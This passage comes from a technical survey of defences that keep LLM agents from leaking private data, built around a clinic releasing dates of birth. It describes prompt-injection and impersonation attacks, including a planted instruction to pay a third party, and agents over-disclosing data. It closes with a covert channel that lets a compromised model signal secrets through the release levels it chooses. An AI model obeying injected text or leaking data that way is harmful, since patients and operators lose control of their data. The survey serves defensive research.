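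A second theorem limits the chance that a runtime guesses a live handle. If each handle is a random string of b bits and N handles are live, the chance that any of q guesses is correct is at most qN/2^b. Ma and Schmid require at least 128 bits, so a billion guesses against a million live handles would succeed with a probability of at most about 3 in 10^24.

That theorem applies to a version in which the runtime receives only handles. The version Ma and Schmid tested also provides summaries, which protect much less. They compared the summaries of 122 pairs of records that differed in one sensitive place. For 35 pairs the summaries differed too, so a hostile runtime could tell the records apart. The gateway reliably replaced well-formed email addresses and account numbers with tokens, but differences in the first 512 characters of free text always appeared in the summaries. If a doctor's letter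 opened with the patient's date of birth, the model would probably receive it.

In the main tests, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, 4 of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded (0.6%), compared with 31.5% against an undefended agent. The policy permitted all four. In three, it allowed the type of action without tying it to the right person or context, and in the fourth, it allowed a change to the wrong item. A clinic's table would have a similar gap if it set a single ceiling for all "insurers".

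On AgentLeak, a benchmark for private data escaping from agents, data leaked in 16 of 496 attacked scenarios (3.2%), compared with 94% with no defence. Fifteen of the 16 leaks were in the agent's final response, which is the worst place for a data-release mediator to leak because the requester receives it.

Ma and Schmid also removed the two protections one at a time in 24 attacked AgentLeak scenarios. Without handles, messages between agents leaked private data in five scenarios. Without the executor's check, no data leaked that way, but nothing would have stopped a hostile runtime from taking unauthorised actions. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect from the design.

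SecureClaw depends on its trusted components working properly. Ma and Schmid set out what fails if an adversary takes over each one. They also cover an optional version that splits the policy engine between two evaluators so that neither learns the details of a request.

| Compromised component | What fails |
|---|---|
| Runtime, including the model | Neither guarantee. The adversary still gets whatever the summaries reveal and the policy allows. |
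| Gateway | Confidentiality, because the gateway can disclose the raw data. It can also misstate requests before approval. |
| Data store | Confidentiality. If the adversary can also alter the records behind the handles, a handle may lead to the wrong data. |
| Policy engine | Control over actions, because the engine can approve forbidden requests. Information sent to it for a decision is also exposed. |
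| One of two evaluators | The assurance that approvals are correct, because a malicious evaluator can submit false results that pass authentication. The privacy proof no longer applies either. |
| Both evaluators | Control over actions, and the privacy of requests. |
| Executor | All control over actions. Any protected data it fetches may also be exposed. |

In the standard version, an adversary who takes over any one of the four trusted components can defeat at least one guarantee. The clinic's simpler rule has the same weakness, because an adversary who can edit the table of ceilings does not need to manipulate the model.

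Ordinary mistakes in marking fields can also cause leaks. When Ma and Schmid deliberately left about 1% of protected fields unmarked, protected values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked scenarios. With 20% unmarked, they leaked in 85. Marking too many fields did less harm. With up to 20% of harmless fields marked as protected, nothing leaked and the agent still completed about 82% of its tasks.

### Composable Trust for Language Models

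The system in *Composable Trust for Language Models* is closest to the clinic's stricter rule, because the model has no say in which operation runs. Shkolnikov gives each input a trust level according to the channel it arrives on, whatever the input claims about itself. From most to least trusted, the channels are the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and results from tools and the web. Software called the monitor then applies five rules:

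- A value made from several inputs takes the lowest trust level among them.
- Only an authorisation from outside the text can raise a trust level.
- An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it meet a fixed threshold.
- Data keeps its label when it passes through intermediate steps.
- The operation comes from the most trusted channel present.

At the clinic, the instruction to answer requests for dates of birth would arrive on the operator's channel, and the insurer's letter would arrive on the user's channel. Nothing in the letter could turn the operation into an export of the whole patient file.

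The number of trust levels is finite, so a program could check the rules exhaustively. It checked 8,729 configurations of inputs and found none in which a less trusted input changed the operation or authorised an action. A further argument extends the result to inputs of any depth. This property, noninterference for actions, holds even if the model's supplier is hostile.

The text of the answer has no such proof. To protect it, the model first rewrites each less trusted input as plain statements without commands, and then answers from labelled blocks. In tests with Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of planted instructions that the system resisted from 27% to 94%. Against an attacker that adapted to the defence, the system resisted in 87% of 30 scenarios. In one failure, the model wrote a haiku instead of the summary the operator had requested of the relationship between two characters.

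Shkolnikov argues that such failures do limited damage because they change only the answer and trigger no action. A mediator's answer is itself the release, so a failure there is serious. The trust levels also record how far the system should rely on an input, not who may read it. So if the operator had authorised a reply to the insurer, the proof would still hold even if the model copied the full date into that reply.

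### What happens to the model's judgement

A clinic adds a language model because requests and records call for judgement, and the table removes only part of that judgement. The model can't approve more detail than the table allows, so if the insurer had an excellent reason to need the full date, somebody at the clinic would have to change the table. But under the minimum rule, the model can still read the letter and recognise that less detail would do.

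For the larger systems, the cost shows up in how many tasks they complete when nobody is attacking them.

| System | Test | Completed without the defence | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as adapted by Ma and Schmid | 97 AgentDojo tasks | 70.1% | 29.9% |
| SecureClaw | 97 AgentDojo tasks | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| FIDES with GPT-4o | AgentDojo, average of the four settings | 84.3% | 50.0% |
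| Shkolnikov's system | 30 text tasks | 77% | 73% |

The tests used different models and procedures, so the FIDES row isn't directly comparable with those above it. SecureClaw's figure also depends on trusted code replacing handles with real values before scoring. In separate runs, the agent completed 55 of the 97 tasks with that replacement and 45 without it.

CaMeL has the largest loss, though Ma and Schmid's adapter may account for some of it. Garby and colleagues also found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. They then built their own agent, Randori, in a programming language for which they had produced a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference. They report that Randori, with enforcement always on, resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. It also completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did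 without its policy checks, so at least on those tasks, the stronger guarantee didn't reduce useful work.

FIDES lost about 34 percentage points. Roughly 24 came from hiding data in variables, before any policy check applied. GPT-4o mixed up variable names and didn't always query the hidden data when it needed to. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES without policy checks was 6.3 points behind an ordinary agent. Much of the loss therefore reflects the limits of an older model and should shrink as models improve.

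The policy checks account for the other 10 points or so, and better models may not recover all of them. Costa and colleagues found that many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent when the file is untrusted. The right next step depends on what the agent reads in more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, compared with 10% or less in the other two settings.

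When SecureClaw's executor blocks an action, it returns a fixed message that suggests a permitted alternative, such as saving a draft for approval, so the task can continue. On a sample of 50 attacked tasks from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, these messages raised completion from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded with or without them.

A mediator for dates of birth should lose less than these general-purpose agents, because it never has to follow instructions in the insurer's letter and needs the model to judge only how much detail would be enough. The clinic would lose more with a doctor's letter, because it needs the model to choose the words.

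## Looking up the policy in trusted code

Trusted code never releases more than the ceiling c(k), but that protects the patient only if the policy key k describes the real request. Each fact in the key therefore needs a source that the adversary can't write to.

For the claim about the knee operation, the clinic could fill in the key like this:

| Fact | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The insurer | Its login |
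| Field | Date of birth | The database column that the software is about to read |
| Destination | The claims office | The clinic's contract records |
| Purpose | Paying a claim | The insurer's letter, as the model reads it |

The purpose is the odd one out, because it comes from prose that the insurer wrote and passes through the model.

The clinic can get the field wrong. If the model supplied one field name for the lookup and another for the database query, it could look up the ceiling for an appointment date and then fetch a birthday. Karthikeyan and colleagues' AgentCrypt prevents this mismatch by storing a policy with every database cell and having a single tool fetch both. When the personnel assistant confuses Aron with Aaron, the tool encrypts Aaron's salary for Aaron's manager, so Aron's manager receives it but can't read it. She still doesn't get the answer she wanted, because the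 design protects privacy but doesn't make the assistant more accurate.

The clinic's key also doesn't identify the patient the insurer is asking about. A real clinic would need to add to the key whether the patient is one of the insurer's customers, and get that from its billing records.

### Who is asking

A person can claim any identity in a conversation, and models often act on the claim. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested three models that had been shown tools they were told not to use. The models chose those tools in 48% to 68% of adversarial scenarios. Claims of rank, such as a message from someone posing as the chief financial officer, were the most effective, with unauthorised use in up to 96% of cases. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt helped, but the models still broke the rule in 4% to 37% of cases, and the more capable ones weren't reliably better. Uppala's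 remedy is a proxy that checks the requester's attributes and removes forbidden tools before they reach the model. The model then can't choose them, as long as the attributes are correct.

AgentCrypt ties identity to cryptographic keys through identity-based encryption, in which any text, such as an email address or a role name, can serve as a public key. A trusted key service holds a master secret and gives the matching private key only to people authorised for that role. If an impostor convinces the model that he is the system administrator and asks for another patient's history, the request still runs under the key of the user who logged in, so he gets a refusal or text he can't decrypt. Karthikeyan and colleagues tested 74 impersonation scenarios and found no leaks.

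AgentCrypt also checks the final recipient's permissions before it produces any output. It relies on an outside identity provider for this check. Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest using a login token that works only for someone who can prove they hold a particular key, so a thief can't use a copied token without that key.

Identifying the requester is more complicated when the insurer sends a software assistant instead of a person. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes mechanisms that establish who is acting, tie permissions to a particular agent or tool, and limit what one party can delegate to another. At the clinic, the login would have to identify both the assistant and the claims handler using it. Otherwise, a junior employee could get whatever the assistant's most senior user is entitled to.

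### Where the data is going

The insurer's letter may ask the clinic to reply to a new address. The model can read and repeat that address, but the clinic shouldn't take a destination from the letter or the model.

Hempel and colleagues turn this into a general rule in KAIROS. The values that steer an action, such as its destination, its recipient or the command it runs, must be derivable from a trusted source. Other values needn't be, since a summary of an email properly contains the email's words. KAIROS asks three questions about each action:

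1. Does an explicit rule forbid it? If so, the monitor refuses.
2. Does every steering value come from a trusted source?
3. May the destination receive data this sensitive?

If the last two answers are yes, the monitor releases the action. Otherwise it passes the decision to an oracle, which is a second language model by default.

To answer the second question, the monitor keeps a set of trusted values. The set starts with values from the operator's policy and from the user's task, if the operator trusts the task. The monitor adds values that the agent reads from sources the operator has declared trusted, but never adds anything the agent writes. In the prototype, a value is "derivable" only if it matches a member of the set, ignoring capitalization and spaces. So the monitor would release a request carrying only public data to an address in the user's task, but would defer the same request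 if the address came from an email.

With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, KAIROS reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refuses everything it would otherwise defer to the oracle, a second model. Attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 85.1% with the oracle. The lookup therefore provides most of the security, and the oracle lets the agent do work that the lookup alone would block. The oracle is still vulnerable to an attacker that rewrites its injections to get past the defence. In another test, 8.8% of such attacks succeeded, mostly where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document.

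A clinic can probably use the strict version, because it knows its insurers' addresses in advance and can refuse every other destination without calling a second model. It would have to mark the contract records as trusted and the letter as untrusted, because here the person who sets the task may be the adversary.

Matching fails in two ways. It can't distinguish an attacker's value from an identical trusted one, so an address that somebody has slipped into the contract records will pass. It also misses values that the agent has rewritten. This is harmless for destinations, because an unrecognised address leads to deferral, but dangerous for sensitive data, because the monitor won't recognise a birthday that the model has spelled out in words. KAIROS therefore has to assume that the agent doesn't disguise values.

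### Finding the rule

Once the key is complete, software can look up the rule. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a policy decision point evaluates the request against the rules and a policy enforcement point restricts access accordingly. The article argues that both should finish before anyone assembles the model's prompt, so that the model receives only data it may use. At the clinic, a model drafting the reply to a claim would receive "1987" instead of the full date.

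The simplest lookup compares all four facts with each row of the table and returns the matching row's ceiling. Larger tables have general rows, such as one for "any insurer", and then several rows may match. The clinic can take the lowest of their ceilings, so that adding a general row never raises the ceiling set by a specific one.

Similarly, AgentCrypt lets someone read an answer that draws on several pieces of data only if they are entitled to see all of them. The software joins the policies into one composite identity, and the key service issues the matching key only to people authorised for every part. This stops the leak of Charlie's salary, because only people permitted to see that salary can read an answer that depends on it. The rule would also block harmless statistics such as a departmental average, so AgentCrypt lets administrators approve particular calculations in advance and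 give the results a separate policy.

If no row matches, the ceiling is 0. Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the equivalent case by deleting policies from random cells in ten databases and sending 120 queries for those cells. The software stopped every time before returning any data, and its error message didn't depend on the missing value. The software can't detect a policy that is present but wrong.

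Organisations with many rules usually write them in a policy language. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) names four: XACML, NGAC, Rego and Cedar. In Cedar, which Amazon developed, the clinic's rule for claims might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Organisation::"Insurer",
  action == Action::"ReleaseBirthYear",
  resource == Field::"DateOfBirth"
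)
when {
  context.purpose == "claim" &&
  context.destination == "claims office"
};
```

Cedar denies a request unless a "permit" rule matches, and any matching "forbid" rule overrides every permit. It returns only yes or no, so the clinic needs a separate action for each level of detail. Trusted code can check level 3, then 2, then 1, and use the first level Cedar allows as the ceiling.

### When the model names the purpose

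Suppose the clinic can learn the purpose only from the letter. The model reads the letter and chooses a purpose label, and trusted code supplies the rest of the key. The clinic can no longer guarantee that it will stay within the ceiling for the insurer's real purpose, because the model's label affects which row of the table the code looks up.

Let P be the set of purposes the model may name, and let c(p) be the ceiling for purpose p with the other three facts fixed. The guarantee becomes:

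r ≤ the largest c(p) for any p in P

For this insurer the largest ceiling is 2, for claims, so a mislabelled marketing letter can obtain "1987". The full date is still safe, because no purpose has a ceiling of 3. The stricter rule r = c(k) doesn't help, since k now depends on the model.

The clinic can limit the damage by recording a separate address for each purpose. If a marketing letter were labelled as a claim, the birth year would then go to the claims office, and the marketing staff would get it only if someone in that office passed it on.

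*MetaPermit* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for agents. A language model assigns attributes to each proposed action, and a fixed policy decides based on those attributes. In one example, Alice asks an agent to refund Bob, but a note planted in the list of transactions contains an instruction to send $1,500 to Eve. The model labels the payment to Eve as misaligned with Alice's request, the policy blocks it, and the agent goes on to refund Bob. The policy treats actions with the same labels the same way, but it can't correct a wrong label. MetaPermit also assumes that the adversary can't change the user's request, whereas at the clinic the adversary may have written the request.

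*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li et al., 2025) proposes giving the model's reading even more weight. The proposed system would infer a user's goal, to distinguish a legitimate request for a summary from an attempt to extract raw data, and adjust its answer to fit. Li et al. want more flexibility than a fixed list offers when rules are ambiguous. But the requester writes much of the evidence the system would use to infer that goal.

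The clinic can regain a tighter guarantee in several ways. It could have the insurer, rather than the model, choose the purpose by declaring it on a form. The insurer's staff could still tick "claim" for a marketing project, but the clinic would have a record of the false statement, which a contract could penalise. A stronger option is to authenticate the purpose. The clinic gives the insurer's claims department its own credentials, and the code reads the purpose from them. The code can also check the claim number against the clinic's invoices. The guarantee is then c(k) again, as long as the insurer keeps the credentials within the claims department.

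The code can also narrow the labels for each requester. If the insurer's research partner has its own login and never handles claims, the code can reject "claim" as a label for that login, which lowers the largest ceiling from 2 to 1. This has almost no downside, but it doesn't help with a login that serves all three purposes.

The clinic could also ask the model to list every plausible purpose, then apply the lowest ceiling among them. This works well when an uncompromised model is unsure of the purpose. Given the letter about "reviewing outcomes among older members", it could list research and marketing, and the insurer would get nothing until it explained its purpose. But a compromised model would list only "claim". To prevent that, trusted code would have to draw up the list. For a login that serves all three purposes, the lowest ceiling would then always be 0, so genuine claims would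 fail too.

| How the clinic determines the purpose | Most that a marketing letter can obtain with a compromised model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks from all three labels | 1987 | None |
| Insurer declares it on a form | 1987, if the insurer lies | Staff must fill in the form |
| Department's credentials establish it | Nothing | The insurer must manage separate credentials |
| Model picks, but the login excludes "claim" | 30 to 39 | Claims need a different login |
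| Lowest ceiling among purposes the model lists | 1987 | Some honest requests get less |
| Lowest ceiling among all purposes open to the login | Nothing | Claims from that login get nothing |

Authenticated purposes are the best choice where the insurer will cooperate. The code can still use the model by looking up one ceiling for the authenticated purpose and another for the purpose the model infers, then applying the lower of the two. If claims credentials arrive with a letter about a product launch, the clinic sends nothing. Because the model's reading can only lower the ceiling, this keeps some of the judgement that Li et al. want without letting a requester raise the ceiling through the wording of a request.

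### Rules that a model translated from prose

A language model can do much of the work of turning the clinic's written policy into the table. This is safer than having a model interpret the policy again for every request, because people can review a fixed table before anyone relies on it, and the insurer's next letter can't change it.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* concludes that interpreting a prose policy reliably is harder for a model than writing the code. It describes a pipeline that breaks prose policies into components, validates them, and then compiles and tests the resulting Rego code.

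Formal checks don't fully solve this. *AutoCedar* (2026) has a model write Cedar policies and uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, to check them against a verification plan. But it produces the policies and the plan from the same prose, so a misreading could end up in both.

A more direct check is to give a language model each rule with its source sentence and ask whether the sentence states the rule. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports a test of this check on 650 deliberate errors, such as a wrong actor or a permission turned into a prohibition. The check caught 94.6% of them, and at least 86.7% of each kind, but missed about 35 wrong rules, so a clinic would want a person to read the table as well.

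### NOMOS

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured what goes wrong when software enforces such rules exactly as a model wrote them. NOMOS compiles a written policy into a gate, ordinary software that allows or blocks each action an agent proposes. Each rule lists the tools it covers, a condition and the policy sentence it came from. A "while" rule blocks an action while the condition holds, and an "until" rule blocks it until the condition holds. If a fact is missing, an "until" rule blocks the action, but a "while" rule lets it through.

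The compiler has four steps:

1. Software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a list that a person has prepared. It does this five times.
3. Software checks each proposed rule and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. Software keeps the rules that a majority of the five runs produced.

The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the agent claims that the user has approved a payment, the gate ignores the claim.

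The checks in step 3 use no language model. They need only the rule, a list of the tools and their arguments, and two small tables showing which arguments each condition reads and which tools can satisfy it. Yu and colleagues counted the defects in two customer-service policies from the τ²-bench benchmark.

| Defect in the proposed rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the very tool that would satisfy its condition | 0 | 4 |
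| Demands the customer's confirmation for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

The retail policy, for example, requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no customer could have been authenticated. In a separate trial with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

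A rule can pass all these checks and still misstate the policy. One telecom policy required the agent to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by running the rule on recorded conversations, where it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

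With the finished rules, the share of data-changing actions that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer, as measured by a separate set of handwritten rules. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke two clauses for which the compiler had never produced a rule. NOMOS allows any action that no rule blocks, so a clause the model misses goes unenforced, whereas a row missing from the clinic's table leads to a refusal.

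#### The cost of one missing check

Yu and colleagues also ran NOMOS on AgentDojo, where a single mismatch between a rule and a tool could disable the protection. One rule was meant to block messages to unknown recipients by reading an argument called "recipient", but the email tool's argument was called "recipients". The rule's condition was never true, so it never blocked an email. A further check compares the names and, where possible, substitutes a broader condition that reads whichever argument holds the tool's target.

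| Setting | Attacks carried out without this check | With it | Ordinary tasks completed without the gate | With the gate | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 14.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% | 76.2 |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% | 22.5 |
| Banking | No defect to repair | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 |
| Travel | 2.1% | 0.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% | 5.0 |

The Slack comparison best isolates the effect of the repair, because the two sets of rules differed in nothing else. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none. For travel and workspace, the model had extracted the rules again, so chance differences between extractions may account for some of the change. But when Yu and colleagues applied the repair to the older rules and replayed the successful attacks, the repaired rules blocked an attacker-ordered action every time.

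The losses vary so much because the gate mostly allows only targets the user named. In Slack, people ask the agent to open a link or message a channel that it has to find by reading, and the gate can't distinguish these targets from ones an attacker planted. The repair reduced completed Slack tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the faulty rule had been letting legitimate messages through along with the attacks. Banking customers usually pay someone they have named or paid before. The banking and travel losses are small enough to be due to chance, because those tests had only 16 and 20 tasks. The clinic should be closer to banking than to Slack, because it replies to organisations it already knows.

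These security results deserve some caution. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and several of their clauses for Slack, travel and workspace name things that the attacks target. They have published the rules but not the compiler or the gate.

Even in banking, where no money reached an attacker's account, the agent followed an attacker's instructions in 8 of 288 attacked runs and paid people the customer had paid before. The policy allowed these payments. Yu and colleagues also warn that an attacker could become a known counterparty by sending the customer an unsolicited payment. The clinic would have the same problem if it added an address to its contract records whenever an insurer wrote from a new one, so a person should approve each entry.

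NOMOS controls actions but not text. Rules compiled this way could stop a doctor's letter from going to the wrong office, but they couldn't detect whether the letter mentioned the patient's birthday.

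## Releasing the least information needed

The clinic's table sets the most data that may be released for a given purpose, but the task often needs less. Data minimization is the principle that nobody should collect, use or share data a task doesn't require. Many privacy laws include it, though *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that routine click-to-consent screens override it in practice.

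A mediator can limit both the data it gives the model and the data it releases. If the clinic gives the model less data, a compromised model has less to leak. Sending less data to the insurer also reduces what the insurer learns, even when nobody is attacking.

### What the model is shown

*AirGapAgent* is an early design for limiting what a model sees. It is meant for a personal assistant that holds a user's details and deals with outsiders such as restaurants and recruiters. It works like this:

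1. The user states a task, such as booking a table.
2. One language model, the minimizer, reads the task and the user's data and picks the fields that the task needs. The outsider hasn't sent anything yet.
3. A second model talks to the outsider. It receives only the fields that the minimizer picked.
4. If the outsider asks for anything else, the system can refer the question to the user, who may approve that one field.

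Nothing the outsider writes reaches the minimizer. The outsider can still trick the second model, but that model can reveal only the fields from step 2.

The researchers tested this with 20 invented users. In the attacks, the outsider added a made-up justification to its question. The table shows the share of private answers that stayed protected on the easier part of the test.

| Model | One model with all the data, plain question | Same, under attack | *AirGapAgent*, plain question | Same, under attack |
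|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 95.7% | 90.9% |

A field counted as protected if the minimizer left it out, so every failure in the last two columns involves a field the minimizer wrongly passed on. The second model usually withheld these fields when the outsider asked plainly, but disclosed more of them under attack. GPT-4's ten-point drop therefore comes from the minimizer's mistakes, and the attacks did not break the separation between the two models.

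The minimizer makes more of those mistakes when the task is vague. On the full set of tasks, protection averaged 96.8% when the minimizer was given the specific task. It fell to 68.6% when the minimizer was given only the general area, such as "recommendations", even though the outsider used no tricks. The minimizer also left out some fields the task needed. With Gemini Ultra and plain questions, the assistant answered 88.7% of the appropriate questions correctly, compared with 98.9% for the single model. A field that seems harmless can also reveal another, as when an email address contains its owner's name.

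*AirGapAgent* assumes that the user who sets the task can be trusted. At the clinic, the task comes from the insurer's letter unless the clinic defines it another way, for instance from the policy key and its own invoice for the knee operation. If the letter reached the minimizer, the insurer could again influence which fields the minimizer selects.

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) defines the minimum as the least revealing version of a prompt that still gets a useful answer from a given model. It reports that even the frontier models of the time had trouble predicting this minimum. It also reports that more capable models can give useful answers with less private data, so the minimum may shrink as models improve.

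*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies minimization to assistants that send a user's screen contents to a remote model. A program on the user's device scores each screen element for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it, then keeps it, replaces it with something vaguer, or removes it. This prevents a login code in a background window from reaching a remote model that is only booking a flight.

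#### When the model can fetch more

Giving a model only a short summary offers little protection if the model can look up the rest. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fill in web forms. In one task, the user wants to return a purchase and gives the agent a few details about it. The website's form also requires a detail the user left out, which the agent can find in the user's logged-in account. While looking for it, the agent reads other records. The website contains no hidden instructions, but its helper text suggests that extra information would speed up the process.

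The researchers tried four such tasks on three agent frameworks. They scored over-disclosure from 0 to 100, based on how many kinds of sensitive information an agent submitted and how sensitive they were. Successful runs averaged 36.2. On average, the agents also submitted 38.6% of the details the researchers were tracking about other people, such as travelling companions and family members.

Telling the agents which sources they could use raised the share of runs that completed the task without an improper disclosure from 10.3% to 23.3%, but the share that completed the task at all fell to about 30%. Some agents entered placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields, and the forms rejected them.

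A check just before submission worked better. A separate model compared each optional field with the user's summary and cleared whatever the summary didn't support. In a test with three models, this cut the over-disclosure score from 32.4 to 1.2 without changing how many tasks succeeded. The check never cleared required fields, though, and GPT-5.4 sometimes put sensitive details in them. The checker is also a language model, so an adversary might manipulate it.

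The clinic can fix this with least privilege, which means giving the model only the access it needs. If a reply gives only the year of a date, 1987, the model drafting it shouldn't have a database login that lets it look up the day and month, 14 March.

### What leaves

Agents also send too much when they already have the data. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave three models 20 everyday requests and inspected what they passed to outside tools. Between 81% and 88% of the calls contained private data that the tool didn't need. For instance, if a user asked about the weather near her oncologist, the agent might send the weather service the name and street address of a cancer hospital when the city was enough. Explicit privacy instructions reduced the rate to between 36% and 76%. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all well behind current ones, so these rates may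 be out of date.

Li and Xu propose software that rewrites each outgoing call. It can delete a field, make it less specific, shorten it or replace it with a dummy value. On 307 live calls, it reduced their measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and the calls stayed valid. But the software first has to recognise private data in the model's output, and in its basic form it found only 43% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers. It isn't designed to handle prompt injection, and a compromised model could probably get past it by wording the data unusually.

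Code doesn't have this problem if it starts from the stored record, where the date of birth is already in a known field. It then needs a rule for each field.

### Minimizing field by field

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a system of such rules for businesses that use AI agents. The paper is a company's own account of software that runs in a few private pilots, and the company hadn't released the code at the time of writing.

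A policy engine has to approve each action an agent proposes, and a permanent ledger records it. Both can easily accumulate personal data, and deleting an entry from the ledger breaks it. Oswal's system minimizes the data sent to both. It doesn't change the action itself, so an approved email still goes out in full. The clinic could use the same method on its own log and on the data it releases.

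The rules apply to individual fields because a rule for a whole type of action would be too crude. For example, enforcing a policy that forbids emails outside the company requires some information about the recipient but none about the subject line. Each field of each action therefore belongs to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Fields that belong in it | What the policy engine receives | Example from an email |
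|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule may need the value, and it doesn't identify anyone | The raw value | Size of the message |
| Derived | A rule may need it, but the raw value identifies someone | A projection | Recipient's address |
| Payload | No rule has a legitimate use for it | Nothing | Subject line |

Five projections serve the derived tier. Oswal sets out what each one can still give away.

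| Projection | What it keeps | What an observer can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient domain | The part of an email address after the last @ | The recipient's organisation and, over time, everyone the company corresponds with |
| Known payee | Whether the payee is on the operator's list | One yes-or-no answer |
| Endpoint host | The name of the outside service | That the agent used, say, a specialist medical service |
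| Endpoint path template | The route in a web address, with recognisable identifiers replaced | The purpose of the route, and any username that looks like an ordinary word |
| Resource path prefix | A file's directory, without the file name | That the file is a patient record |

Suppose an agent wants to email Jane.Doe@Customer.COM with a patient's number in the subject line. The system handles the request in this order:

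1. Software running beside the agent computes a digest, or short check code, of all the original fields.
2. The software looks up the tier of each field. If the table doesn't mention a field, the software drops it.
3. It applies the projections. If the table names a projection that this version of the software lacks, the software refuses to send that field and doesn't try a similar projection.
4. The policy engine receives the domain "customer.com", the size of the message and the number of attachments, and decides.
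5. The ledger records the decision and the digest.

The attachment count in step 4 is itself a projection, though it isn't one of the five that supposedly cover all the company's rules.

Steps 2 and 3 apply the principle of fail-safe defaults to incomplete tables. If the clinic forgot to classify a new field, a rule about that field wouldn't match, but the field wouldn't leak.

Because the digest is computed before the data is minimized, the company can move a field to another tier without invalidating old entries. An auditor who has the original email can recompute the digest and confirm that it matches. But anyone else with access to the ledger can use the same check to test guesses. If a date of birth were the only unknown field, a laptop could quickly try all of the roughly 40,000 possible dates for a person under 110. Adding a long random value to the fields and keeping it out of the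 ledger would prevent this.

The company classified 19 fields across five types of action. Eleven cross as raw values, six as projections and two not at all.

### Where the rules failed

The first version of the resource path projection let an identifier through. It replaced any part of a path that looked like an identifier, meaning a plain number or a standard machine-generated code, and kept the rest, including the file name. It left the company's own sample record, "patient-record-778812", unchanged because the number was attached to words.

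A test caught the error by searching the entire output for the sensitive value. A test that looked only for fields in the wrong place would have missed it. The company changed the projection to drop the whole file name, so its customers can no longer write, for example, a rule that allows only spreadsheets. Oswal concludes that dropping a whole component is safer than trying to clean a string. The clinic's projection from 14 March 1987 to 1987 is also safe because it drops the day and month without having to recognise them.

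The other failure occurred because the company's Python software had its own copy of the tier table, which came to differ from the original. When copies differ, the server may treat a field as private while the software beside the agent sends it. Neither reports an error, because each follows its own table correctly.

The company now generates the table, the policy format and the input checks from a single declaration, but it still relies on tests to keep the versions for its second programming language aligned. The generator's own test originally compared the generated table with the handwritten one. After the company deleted the handwritten table, the test's 49 checks for a while compared the generator's output with itself, so they always passed.

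Oswal also warns that denying unapproved actions by default does nothing to prevent disclosure. If an administrator moves the email subject from the payload tier to the policy tier, subject lines start being recorded in the permanent ledger. No action is refused, so there is no sign that anything has changed. As a safeguard, each customer can set a limit on its own side that the company's table can't exceed, but this limit is off by default.

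Two limitations of the design matter for a data-release mediator. Each field has the same tier for every recipient, whereas the clinic's ceilings depend on the purpose and destination. Oswal also states that the design offers no defence once an attacker controls the agent's process, because the attacker can open other connections.

### Signals below the ceiling

Even if the clinic avoids all these errors and its code applies the right projection every time, a compromised model that has seen a secret can still leak it under the minimum rule through the levels it chooses, as in the earlier example of the patients with diabetes.

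The capacity of this channel is easy to calculate. If a request covers n fields with ceilings c₁ to cₙ, the model can produce at most

(c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … × (cₙ + 1)

different combinations of levels, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the most it can signal in bits. With six fields and four permitted levels each, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, or 12 bits. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, or about 30 bits, so three requests are enough to send one. Every release would be within its ceiling, and the nine-digit number could come from a field whose own ceiling is 0.

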